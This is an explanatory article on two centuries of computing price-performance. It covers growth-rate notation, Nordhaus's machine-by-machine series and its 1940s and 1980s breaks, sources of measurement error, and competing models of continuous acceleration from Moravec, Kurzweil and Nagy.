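# Accelerations and slowdowns in computing price-performance over two centuries

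## What is measured and what counts as a change of rate

Computing price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Economists and engineers have traced it from clerks adding figures by hand to the chips that train today's AI models. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the manual calculation of 1850 and the machines of 2006. Before the 1940s, the price fell by around 3 percent a year, roughly in step with productivity growth in the rest of the economy. Since then, the doubling time of price-performance has ranged from under a year in some decades to more than three years in others. Forecasting how much AI hardware a budget will buy in ten years requires assuming a rate, and the choice depends on how one interprets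 these changes.

### Speed, dollars and the logarithmic scale

Performance and price can each be measured in more than one way. The speed of AI hardware is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts the FLOP/s that each inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Older series use instructions per second, and for machines from before the Second World War they often use just the time needed for an addition.

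The choice of measure affects the estimated rate of growth. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom fitted trends to data on processor prices and speeds. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that they found tenfold growth every 5.6 years in instructions per second per dollar and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar. At those rates, growth over forty years would differ by a factor of nearly ninety. A historian who used one measure for the early decades and the other for the later ones could mistake the switch for a change of rate.

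Price can mean the purchase price alone or the cost of owning and running the machine, which Nordhaus tries to measure. Adjusting for inflation matters less for recent hardware than for older hardware. If a chip stays at $1,000 while other prices rise by 3 percent a year, it becomes about 3 percent cheaper in real terms each year. That is a small correction to 50 percent annual growth, but as large as the whole yearly improvement before the 1940s.

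Researchers almost always plot price-performance on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On an ordinary scale, the last few years would fill the chart and everything earlier would lie flat along the bottom. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that a straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant growth rate. A steeper line means faster percentage growth, and a bend means the rate has changed.

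### Converting between rates

The slope of such a line is the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. If the rate is *g*, then

- yearly growth = *e*^*g* − 1
- doubling time in years = 0.693 / *g*

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so a logarithmic rate of 0.693 a year is one doubling a year.

| Logarithmic rate per year | Yearly growth in price-performance | Yearly fall in the price of a given speed | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
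|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 3% | 3% | 23 years | 77 years |
| 0.216 | 24% | 19% | 3.2 years | 10.7 years |
| 0.347 | 41% | 29% | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.451 | 57% | 36% | 1.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 0.693 | 100% | 50% | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |
| 0.743 | 110% | 52% | 0.93 years | 3.1 years |

The values 0.451, 0.216 and 0.743 are Nordhaus's estimates for the decades that began in 1945, 1975 and 1985. He prints them as percentages, which can be misread as ordinary percentage changes. If a price fell by 74.3 percent in the ordinary sense, 26 cents of every dollar would remain, and price-performance would almost quadruple in a year. At a logarithmic rate of 74.3 percent, price-performance slightly more than doubles. Nordhaus prefers logarithmic rates because they are symmetric for rises and falls. A doubling is +0.693 and a halving is −0.693, whereas ordinary percentages would give +100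 and −50.

Some sources express growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives one growth rate in three notations. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubles every 9 months, or gains 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. One order of magnitude is 2.303 in natural logarithms, so that 0.40 is a logarithmic rate of 0.92. Epoch AI also estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which means a doubling time of 1.7 years. This rate is also 0.40, but in natural logarithms, so it is less than half the first rate.

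Modest differences in doubling time produce enormous differences in outcome over the periods covered here. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* compares doubling every year with doubling every three years and finds that, after four decades, a chip on the faster path would hold about 100 million times as many transistors.

### Rate changes and level jumps

A rate change, or break in trend, is a lasting change in the slope of the line. A level jump is a one-time gain or loss, after which the old slope resumes. The invented series below all start at 1 and double every two years until year 4.

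| Year | No change | Level jump after year 4 | Rate change after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 32 | 64 | 256 |

With the level jump, one extra doubling arrives between years 4 and 6 and nothing else changes. With the rate change, the doubling time falls from two years to one and stays there. Both series stand at 16 in year 6, and nobody could tell them apart from the data up to that point. The difference matters for forecasting because by year 20 the level-jump series would still be only twice the original trend, while the rate-change series would be 128 times higher than the level-jump series.

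Real data points scatter around their trend, so it takes longer to tell a jump in level from a change in rate. Suppose the level jumped, but the machine recorded for year 6 was a poor bargain that scores 12 where the trend is 16, and the one for year 8 was a good bargain that scores 40 where the trend is 32. Each is off by 25 percent. The recorded values of 4, 12 and 40 grow by a factor of 3 and then 3.3, and an observer would conclude that the logarithmic rate had risen from 0.35 to nearly 0.6 a year and stayed there. Errors of the same size in the opposite direction hide a true rate change, because recorded values of 4, 20 and 48 look like one jump followed by growth close to the old pace. The gap becomes too wide for errors of this size to explain only in year 10, when the value is 64 after a level jump and 256 after a rate change.

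Twenty-five percent is small by historical standards. Nordhaus found that estimates of the performance of early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Dates are uncertain too. Tuomi points out that the 16-kilobit memory chip can be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to perhaps 1983, when it shipped in volume. A series that dated older chips by volume shipment and newer ones by launch would contain a false upward jump of seven years' progress, which is a factor of 11 at a two-year doubling time.

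AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the protocol for a set of case studies of sudden technological advances, uses a rule of thumb under which the expected future rate changes only after two surprising points in a row. The size of each jump is the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce it, minus the years that actually passed, and a jump of more than ten years counts as a discontinuity. The level jump in the table comes to two years and would have to be 32-fold to reach ten. AI Impacts also warns that a stretch that seemed steeper at the time may look like noise around a flatter line after a few slow years. The rule is a judgment call. Another weakness is that AI Impacts calculates past rates from the first and last points of a period, so an error in either carries over directly into the rate.

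Economists have long faced the same problem with national output. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Pierre Perron (1989) modelled the crash of 1929 as a change in the level of the trend and the slowdown after 1973 as a change in its slope. For the later break, he had quarterly output figures going back to the years after the Second World War, whereas Epoch AI's growth rate for the performance per dollar of AI chips is based on only 12 quarters.

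### The hardware, and what people call Moore's law

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and processors compute by turning large numbers of them on and off. An integrated circuit, or chip, consists of many transistors and other components made together on a piece of silicon. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second of the signal that paces a processor's work. A processor core is the part that carries out one sequence of instructions; early microprocessors had one core, and current ones have several or many. A GPU takes this parallelism further, with a large number of simple arithmetic units working at the same time, which has made it the main hardware for training AI.

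Clock speed alone doesn't measure how fast a processor works, because processors differ in how much they do per tick. Tuomi notes that the Intel 8088, the processor in the original IBM PC, needed 12 ticks on average to carry out one instruction, while processors two decades later could complete three or more instructions in one tick. At the same clock speed, the newer processors would carry out at least 36 times as many instructions per second.

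"Moore's law" is a more confusing term, because people use it for several different trends. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 about components per chip. His graph plotted the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest, as the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) explains. Tuomi shows that by the 1990s writers were applying the name to the processing power of a chip, the power of whole computers and the price of computing, usually with a doubling or halving every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore later objected; his own figures were first one year and then two. A colleague at Intel had reached 18 months by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds, so it is an estimate of processor speed. Even good sources mix up these figures. Nordhaus attributes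 the 18-month figure to Moore, and Our World in Data dates the two-year figure to 1965.

Three of these quantities matter for the history of price-performance: components per chip, the speed of one core (also called single-thread performance) and speed per dollar. They rose together for a long time. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic. Each new generation of chips once had twice as many transistors, and designers used the extra ones to complete 1.4 times as many instructions per clock cycle. Each unit of energy could also power 2.8 times as many transistor switchings, so twice as many transistors could run at 1.4 times the clock speed on the same power. Together, the two gains of 1.4 doubled the speed of a core. Later generations still doubled the transistors, but the energy gain fell to a factor of two as Dennard scaling (the rule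 that smaller transistors can run faster at constant power per unit of chip area if voltage shrinks with size) broke down. Powering the additional transistors used all of that gain, so the clock speed could not rise. One core would have become only 1.4 times as fast, so designers used the transistors to double the number of cores.

Transistor counts alone don't show this. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, an average doubling time of 2.03 years. An average between two end points would also hide any change of rate between them. Whether the user notices depends on the task, because extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of a browser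 tab that runs on one core and gains nothing from the others. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. The arithmetic of training an AI model is very easy to divide among cores, so AI hardware could keep improving after single-core improvement had slowed.

Speed per dollar depends on prices too. If a one-core processor costs $200 and its successor has four cores, each 20 percent faster, at the same price, the speed of one core has risen by 20 percent, while total speed and speed per dollar are both 4.8 times as high. If the successor instead costs $960, speed per dollar has not changed. Computer power can also grow faster than chip density. Between 1982 and 2001, by Nordhaus's measure, it grew 18 percent a year faster than an 18-month doubling of chip density would imply.

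Histories of computing price-performance often cite three rate changes. Speed per dollar accelerated in the 1940s, most likely in 1944 according to Nordhaus's data. In 1975 Moore lengthened his forecast doubling time for components per chip from one year to two, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. After about 2005, the speed of a single core rose much more slowly. Each change concerns a different quantity, so the sequence does not show one burst of progress that has been fading ever since. In Nordhaus's series, the fastest decade for speed per dollar began in 1985, ten years after Moore's revision. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s, about a decade after single cores had slowed.

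## Nordhaus's machine-by-machine series and the break of the 1940s

The 1944 date for the first acceleration comes from Nordhaus's dataset of 253 calculating devices, which ranges from a clerk doing sums on paper to the personal computers of 2006. Earlier studies of computer prices began with the mainframes of the 1950s, too late to capture a break in the 1940s. To go further back, Nordhaus needed a measure of speed that applies to people, adding machines and computers, and a measure of cost that includes wages as well as hardware.

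### A common scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus assigns one unit of computer power to a person who can, by hand, add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. This is a natural starting point, because fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the calculator industry took off in the 1870s, and clerks did nearly all sums by hand.

Early machines did little except add, so Nordhaus rates them mainly by their time per addition. For adding machines he used a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add a long column by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. He had less evidence for the abacus. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. By this result, the champion was about four and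 a half times as fast as hand calculation, but the lowest Japanese licence for abacus users required a speed only about 10 percent above it.

A formula by the computer scientist Hans Moravec links these devices to computers. It treats computing as the production of information:

- power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Word length, the size of the numbers the machine handles, and memory are measured in bits, and times are in seconds. The numerator is the information that one operation yields, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk, a five-digit number is 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus allows a memory of one digit, or 3.32 bits. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 and the average time is (49 + 80) / 8 = 16.1 seconds, which gives 0.99, or about one unit.

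For computers from 1944 to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also draws on Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who in 1966 worked out how often real scientific and commercial programs used each kind of operation. In Nordhaus's summary, Knight's formula calculates computing power by dividing a factor based on word length and memory by the time spent on calculation and on moving data in and out. Later machines have scores on benchmarks, sets of programs that testers run and time. The SPEC benchmark of 2000 included chess, file compression and the simulation of fluids.

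Nordhaus links these measures through machines rated on two of them, using the typical ratio between the ratings as a conversion factor. A wrong factor would raise or lower the estimated performance of every machine on one side of the link by the same proportion, which would look like a one-time jump or drop in computing performance.

### What an hour of computing costs

A buyer pays for a computer once and then uses it for years, so Nordhaus converts the price into an hourly charge. Each year he charges 10 percent of the price for interest (after inflation) and 10 percent for depreciation, and he assumes 2,000 hours of use:

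- hourly capital cost = price × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000

An hour of use therefore costs one ten-thousandth of the machine's price. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, lists the figures for each machine in an appendix. ENIAC, an electronic computer funded by the US Army that went into service in 1946, cost about $487,000, or $3.3 million in 1996 dollars. At that rate, it cost $330 an hour, or 9.2 cents a second. Its power was 0.00147 million units on the scale used in the 2002 version, so a million units of power cost $62 per second of use. The appendix gives $62.50, or $65.30 with operating costs.

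The IBM PC of 1981 cost $3,500, or $5,610 in 1996 dollars, which works out at 56 cents an hour. A million units for one second cost $0.00078 in capital and $0.00099 in total. From ENIAC to the IBM PC the total cost fell by a factor of 66,000 in 35 years, a logarithmic rate of 32 percent a year. (The text of the 2002 version puts depreciation at 20 percent, but both of these rows fit 10 percent.)

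The formula applies the same 20 percent charge to a steel adding machine and to a computer that is obsolete in five years, which is surely too low for the computer. If the true charge for computers were 40 percent, each would cost twice as much per hour as the formula implies. That would shift the line for all computers by a factor of two without changing its slope.

These costs are for one second of use, so they must be converted before they can be compared with figures for speed per dollar of hardware. At 2,000 hours of use a year and an annual capital charge of 20 percent, the purchase price is 36 million times the capital cost of a second. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) warns that the figures in the working paper's appendix seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. AI Impacts had not investigated the cause, which may be a confusion between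 units like these. The discrepancy would distort rates of change only if it varied between periods.

### Slow progress before the war

Nordhaus's tables suggest slower gains before the 1940s than the roughly 3 percent a year he reports. The median cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars, fell from $458 for hand calculation to $91.60 for the machines of 1900 to 1939. His growth rates imply about 72 years between the two groups, so the fivefold gain works out to 2.2 percent a year. His regression on the individual machines gives 0.6 percent a year with a standard error of 1.0, which is consistent with no progress at all. The abstract of the first version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), describes perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the war, or 2.3 percent a year. His regression a year later showed the cost of computing rising by 1.5 percent a year up to 1940.

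Costs could rise from one adding machine to the next because most of the cost of using one was the operator's wage. In Nordhaus's appendix, the Victor Model 110 of 1919 and the Marchant Model M of 1935 both add 0.3 numbers a second and have the same power rating. Yet the cost of a million units rises from $5,590 to $9,250, and operating costs account for more than four-fifths of the increase. As long as a person had to key in every figure, higher wages could cancel out any improvement in the machine.

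The choice among these estimates hardly affects the size of the break. In the regression, price-performance grows by 45.1 percent a year in the decade after 1945. That is an acceleration of 42 percentage points from a pre-war rate of 3 percent, or 44.5 points from a rate of 0.6 percent.

### The decade rates

Nordhaus used a Chow test to find when the fast growth began. The test compares one trend line for the whole period with separate lines before and after a candidate year. 1944 fit best, but the years next to it fit nearly as well and the test cannot exclude them with much confidence, so the break can only be dated to the mid-1940s.

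For the decades after the break, Nordhaus fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of the price of computer power, with joins that he placed at 1945, 1955 and so on. Each coefficient measures the change in slope at a join, and the sum of the coefficients up to and including that join gives the rate for the decade that starts there. The table reverses the signs, so a positive change means that price-performance accelerated.

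| Period | Change in yearly rate at its start | Standard error | t-statistic | Logarithmic rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | – | 0.010 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–55 | +0.445 | 0.065 | 6.8 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | −0.026 | 0.108 | −0.2 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | −0.062 | 0.098 | −0.6 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | −0.147 | 0.078 | −1.9 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
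| 1985–95 | +0.527 | 0.083 | 6.3 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | −0.135 | 0.114 | −1.2 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The rate for 1945–55, for example, is 0.006 + 0.445 = 0.451, and the rate for the following decade is 0.451 − 0.026 = 0.425. The t-statistic is the change divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant when its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 meet this standard, both by a wide margin.

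The slowdown of 1975 narrowly misses statistical significance. That is weak evidence against a slowdown, because the rate had also fallen at the two previous joins, and the three declines together took it from 45.1 to 21.6 percent. Testing each step separately can miss a decline spread over thirty years. Nordhaus also compared the median machines of successive decades. By that method, the rate fell from 42.7 percent between the 1950s and the 1960s to 31.1 and then 28.8 percent, then rose to 74.2 percent between the 1980s and the 1990s. He could not determine when the slowdown began or what caused it.

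Improvement averaged 48 percent a year over the slow decade and the fast one that followed, close to the 45.1 percent of the first decade after the war. Data for only 1975 and 1995 would show no change of pace. But the higher rate continued after 1995. Nordhaus puts the average at 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent after 1980, so the acceleration did more than make up for the slow decade.

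The 1985 break is much less firmly dated than the 1944 one. Nordhaus searched for the best year only for the wartime break and placed the later joins at ten-year intervals. In the 2002 version he had put them at 1940, 1950 and so on, and the second acceleration appeared at 1980. The slowdown also had a different date, 1960. He counted it as significant with a t-statistic of 1.89, but in 2007 he did not list a break at 1975 with a t-statistic of 1.88. A smoothly rising growth rate, like the one proposed in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), could also produce an apparent break wherever a join fell.

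### How much of the slow decade is measurement

Around 1980 the performance measure changes from the Moravec and Knight formulas to ratings based on a single machine, Digital's VAX-11/780. Nordhaus's 2002 text sets the VAX at one million units for the newer ratings, but his appendix rates it at 6.38 million on the older formulas. Machines on the newer ratings therefore appear about six times too slow relative to earlier ones. An error of that size, spread over a decade, lowers the yearly rate by 18.5 percentage points, which is more than enough to create a false slowdown.

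By 2007 Nordhaus seems to have corrected most of this. He puts the VAX at about 150 million times hand calculation, near the 173 million that the older formulas imply, and rates later machines as multiples of the VAX. The slow decade remains in the corrected series, so the faulty link cannot fully explain it.

Nordhaus's sample also shifted from mostly mainframes and minicomputers in the 1970s to almost all personal computers and small workstations in the 1990s. For 1985, his appendix lists the IBM PC/AT at $0.00036 for a million units and Digital's VAX 785 minicomputer at $0.0119, or 33 times as much. Some of the acceleration in the 1980s probably reflects this move to a cheaper class of machine. Buyers who made the same move did get more computing for their money, but forecasters should not treat that gain as a lasting rate, because the change of class happens only once.

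The choice of benchmark adds further uncertainty to the recent rates. Nordhaus and Eric Weese compared Nordhaus's index with WorldBench, a test based on ordinary office software. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 52 percent a year on WorldBench and by 62 percent on Nordhaus's index. The ten-point gap is nearly as large as the apparent slowdown of 1995, which was not significant. Both rates are still far above the 36 percent of 1965–75, so the second acceleration appears on either measure.

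### A jump in level or a change of rate

The regression cannot distinguish a sudden jump in the 1940s from a period of faster growth. Its lines must meet at the joins, so it fits any sudden gain as a steeper slope. Suppose computing had become 100 times cheaper in 1946 and had then returned to its earlier slow rate of improvement. Spread over the ten years from 1945, a hundredfold gain is 46 percent a year, almost exactly the rate Nordhaus found for 1945–55. The large t-statistic for 1945 therefore cannot show on its own that the rate had changed.

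There was in fact a jump. Some prices for a million units of power in Nordhaus's 2002 appendix, in 1996 dollars:

| Machine | Year | Main technology | Additions per second | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | Mechanical | 0.3 | $3,620 |
| IBM Type 601 | 1933 | Electromechanical | 2.5 | $2,480 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays | 3.3 | $15,200 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 | $65 |
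| IBM 604 | 1948 | Vacuum tubes | 2,000 | $15 |
| EDSAC | 1949 | Vacuum tubes | 710 | $12 |

The cost of arithmetic fell unevenly. Arithmetic on ENIAC was 38 times cheaper than on the IBM machine of 1933 and more than 200 times cheaper than on the Harvard Mark I, which was only two years older than ENIAC.

Growth after 1955 distinguishes the two readings. If the 1940s had brought only a jump, growth would have fallen back to a few percent a year afterward, and the regression would have shown a deceleration of about 0.44 at the 1955 join. The estimated deceleration is 0.026 with a standard error of 0.108, which puts it almost four standard errors below 0.44.

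The decade medians in Nordhaus's 2007 paper lead to the same conclusion, but one of them needs correcting first. The table of medians has the cost of a million units at $25.70 in the 1940s, $76.40 in the 1950s and $0.0338 in the 1960s, as if computing had become three times dearer before it became 2,000 times cheaper. His table of growth rates has the cost falling by 38.9 percent a year between the 1940s and the 1950s. Computer power rose 71-fold over the same interval at 47.2 percent a year, which means that about nine years separated the two groups. Nine years at 38.9 percent is a 33-fold fall, from $25.70 to about $0.77. The printed 7.64E+01 should almost certainly be 7.64E−01, or 76 cents. The rate for the next interval, 42.7 percent a year, fits 76 cents as well. (The labour cost of computation in the 1980s has a similar slip and is ten times too high.)

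At the old rate of 3 percent a year, the cost would have fallen from 76 cents to about 18 cents by the early 2000s. The median for 2000–2006 is $0.000000000137, more than a billion times lower, a difference that no single jump in the 1940s can explain.

The size of the jump depends on when the faster growth began. In Nordhaus's 2002 comparison of representative machines, the cost fell 109-fold between about 1940 and 1950, and then by 41 percent a year until 2000. Ten years at that rate give a 59-fold fall. If the faster growth began as early as 1940, it would explain nearly all of the decline and leave a factor of less than two for a jump. If it began in 1945, the jump would have to be 14-fold. A dozen or so experimental machines from a few years are not enough to determine either the date of the break or the size of the jump.

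### How far the data can be wrong

Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. He warns of large errors in all the data from before 1945.

Prices are especially hard to establish for the 1940s because many of the machines were prototypes that nobody sold. Nordhaus's notes record estimates of $200,000 and $500,000 for the Harvard Mark I. The price of Konrad Zuse's Z3 leaves out labour, since Zuse built it himself. The cost of EDSAC, a computer built at Cambridge, is known only to lie between £2,500 and a million dollars, and the appendix uses $100,000.

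Errors of this size would ruin a comparison between two neighbouring years, but they matter much less over decades. From the median machine of the 1940s to that of 2000–2006, the cost fell by 46 percent a year for about 57 years. If the starting point were wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate would be 42 or 50 percent. Before the war, a threefold error at one end of the series changes the rate by 1.5 percentage points a year. Growth of 20 percent a year over those 72 years would have required an almost two-million-fold gain. Nordhaus found a fivefold gain, and his starting point is hand calculation, which anyone can check by timing themselves doing sums on paper.

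Mistakes in the links between measures could add up in a way that random errors do not, so Nordhaus tested the chain from end to end. His colleague Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus put those times directly into Moravec's formula and calculated that the machine was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as hand calculation. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, only 13 percent lower.

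The match may look a little closer than it is. Nordhaus's formula as printed, applied to the same times and the memory that his 2002 appendix lists for a Dell of that speed, gives about 1.5 × 10¹¹. But even a threefold drift over a century and a half is only 0.7 percentage points a year. The test covers only addition and multiplication, and it would miss two faulty links whose errors cancel. Nordhaus therefore also compared his index with plain addition speed from 1900 to 1978, a period with the break in the middle. The two grew at nearly the same rate, so the break does not depend on the more elaborate formulas.

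Nordhaus thinks that any remaining bias understates progress. A price index based on addition alone would hardly differ from his, but one based on today's tasks would have fallen faster, because no machine in 1900 could do those tasks at any price.

Knight's data are less reliable evidence for the rates of the 1950s and 1960s. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a blog post that reworks his published figures, notes that Knight never explained where his rental prices came from. Knight mainly studied how speed rises with the price of computer time. For scientific work from 1950 to 1961, he reported that speed rose with price to the power of 1.92. Shape of Code got an exponent of 3.56 from the same figures and could not explain the difference.

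The blog's results also show why rates for these decades depend on the mix of machines. At a given speed, a dollar rented 15 percent more seconds of computer time each year between 1953 and 1961. But faster computers were better value, so customers who kept their hourly spending constant and moved up to faster machines gained more. With the blog's exponent of 2.38 for commercial work, their yearly gain was 1.15 to the power of 2.38, or about 39 percent. Nordhaus's rate for 1955–65 is 53 percent in the same ordinary terms. All of these rates are many times the pre-war rate, but they vary too widely to give forecasters a precise figure for the 1950s.

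### Why the rate changed in the 1940s

Nordhaus attributes the break to the move from mechanical calculators to the direct ancestors of today's computers. He lists the ideas and components that arrived around the start of the war or soon after: stored programs (instructions a machine keeps in memory along with the data), relays, vacuum tubes, the transistor and better software.

In Nordhaus's 2002 appendix, the collapse in the cost of arithmetic came with vacuum tubes, which switch a current with no moving parts. Relay machines such as the Harvard Mark I used switches that an electromagnet physically opens and closes. They could follow a sequence of commands without an operator, yet their arithmetic cost more than that of the better office machines. The collapse did not depend on stored programs, since the appendix classes ENIAC and the IBM 604 as machines without them, and EDSAC, which had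 them, was only slightly cheaper than the IBM 604. Stored programs saved the labour of setting up a new problem, which an index of arithmetic speed does not measure.

The switch to vacuum tubes explains a sudden jump better than it explains sixty years of rapid growth. Sustained growth required electronic parts to keep improving in a way that gears and levers had not, and Nordhaus finds that progress continued almost without interruption as transistors replaced tubes and microprocessors replaced separate transistors. Rapid growth had been under way for two decades when Moore made his first forecast about chips in 1965, so integrated circuits sustained it but did not start it. Nordhaus does not test his explanation against others. The war also brought military funding into computing, including for ENIAC, and a single episode is not enough to separate the effect of the funding from that of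 the technology.

The second acceleration was larger than the first, at 53 percentage points, but no comparable invention accompanied it. In 2002 Nordhaus linked the rapid progress since 1980 to high-level programming languages and the steady improvement of microprocessors. Both began well before the 1980s. Fortran, the first high-level language, dates from 1954, and Intel's first microprocessor dates from 1971. In the 2007 paper Nordhaus stresses how little the basic design of computers changed over the last three decades of his series, which include both his slowest post-war decade and his fastest.

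## Statistical fits: separate breaks or continuous acceleration

A smoothly rising growth rate could have produced some of the apparent breaks in Nordhaus's series. Hans Moravec, whose formula Nordhaus used, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both describe the record as one curve whose growth rate keeps rising. This curve and one with breaks match closely over the twentieth century, but their forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of thousands.

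### The curves of Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the million instructions per second that $1,000 of computer could deliver, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. By his figures, mechanical and electromechanical calculators made calculation a thousand times faster than hand methods between 1900 and 1940, which corresponds to doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His points bend upward on a logarithmic scale, and he inferred that the pace might quicken further.

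Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used 49 machines and found much the same shape. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his view, each technology improves exponentially until its potential is exhausted, and then another takes over. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, explains that he separates the S-shaped path of any single technology from the trend across all of them. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but did not expect that to stop the growth.

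The blog post *transcending moores law* (2009) applies this view to the 1940s, arguing that the Depression and the World Wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term path. Nordhaus's test, however, puts the start of rapid growth in the middle of a war. The curvature is also harder to see than these accounts suggest. In an earlier essay, *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil himself described the machines since 1890 as "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart.

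Kurzweil later fitted an equation to the twentieth-century machines, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

- log₁₀ *S* = 6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00

For 1900 this gives 6 − 11 = −5, or about one calculation a day. For 2000 it gives 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations a second. The growth rate rises by 1.2 percent a year, which shortens the doubling time from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil used the equation to predict that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain.

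To explain the shape, he also assumed that speed per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to speed per dollar multiplied by the resources spent on computing. Under these assumptions, speed per dollar grows exponentially if resources stay constant. If resources grow exponentially, the growth rate of speed per dollar rises in proportion to them.

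The acceleration could be real, but this explanation does not account for its size. The explanation requires resources to grow at 1.2 percent a year, the growth rate in the fitted equation. Kurzweil put those resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2 percent growth, the world would have been spending around $280 billion a year on computing in 1900, decades before the first electronic computer. Actual spending must have grown much faster, so the theory predicts far more acceleration than Kurzweil found, unless extra resources bring steeply diminishing returns.

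### The models as equations

Nagy and colleagues compared four models. With *P* for performance and *t* for the year, they are:

- constant growth: ln *P* = α + β*t*
- one break, in year τ: ln *P* = α + β*t* up to τ, and α + β*t* + γ(*t* − τ) afterwards
- double exponential: ln *P* = ζ + *e*^(η + θ*t*)
- hyperbola: ln *P* = (1/λ) × ln[1 + λ(α + β*t*)]

In the model with a break, the logarithmic growth rate is β before the break and β + γ after it. In the double exponential, the form of Kurzweil's equation, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year. The hyperbola reduces to constant growth as λ approaches zero, and its growth speeds up if λ is negative.

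A negative λ also means that the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero. If the doubling time were four years in 1900 and one year in 2000, it would reach zero in 2033, and the formula would then give infinite performance. Kurzweil had considered equations of this kind but preferred the double exponential, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

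### What the statistical test found

The data came from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who compiled long records of data storage, data transmission and calculation in 2006. Nagy and colleagues tested six series, including MIPS and MIPS per inflation-adjusted dollar. They kept only machines that beat every earlier one in their series. They also allowed for errors that come in runs, where a machine above the trend is likely to have neighbours above it too. An ordinary regression counts each machine in such a run as independent evidence, so it can show a bend where there is none.

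In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so the hyperbola fitted better than constant growth. The line with one break also fitted better than constant growth in a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the data are under the more flexible model. This second result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the fitting procedure selects the most favourable year for the break and the standard test does not fully account for this selection.

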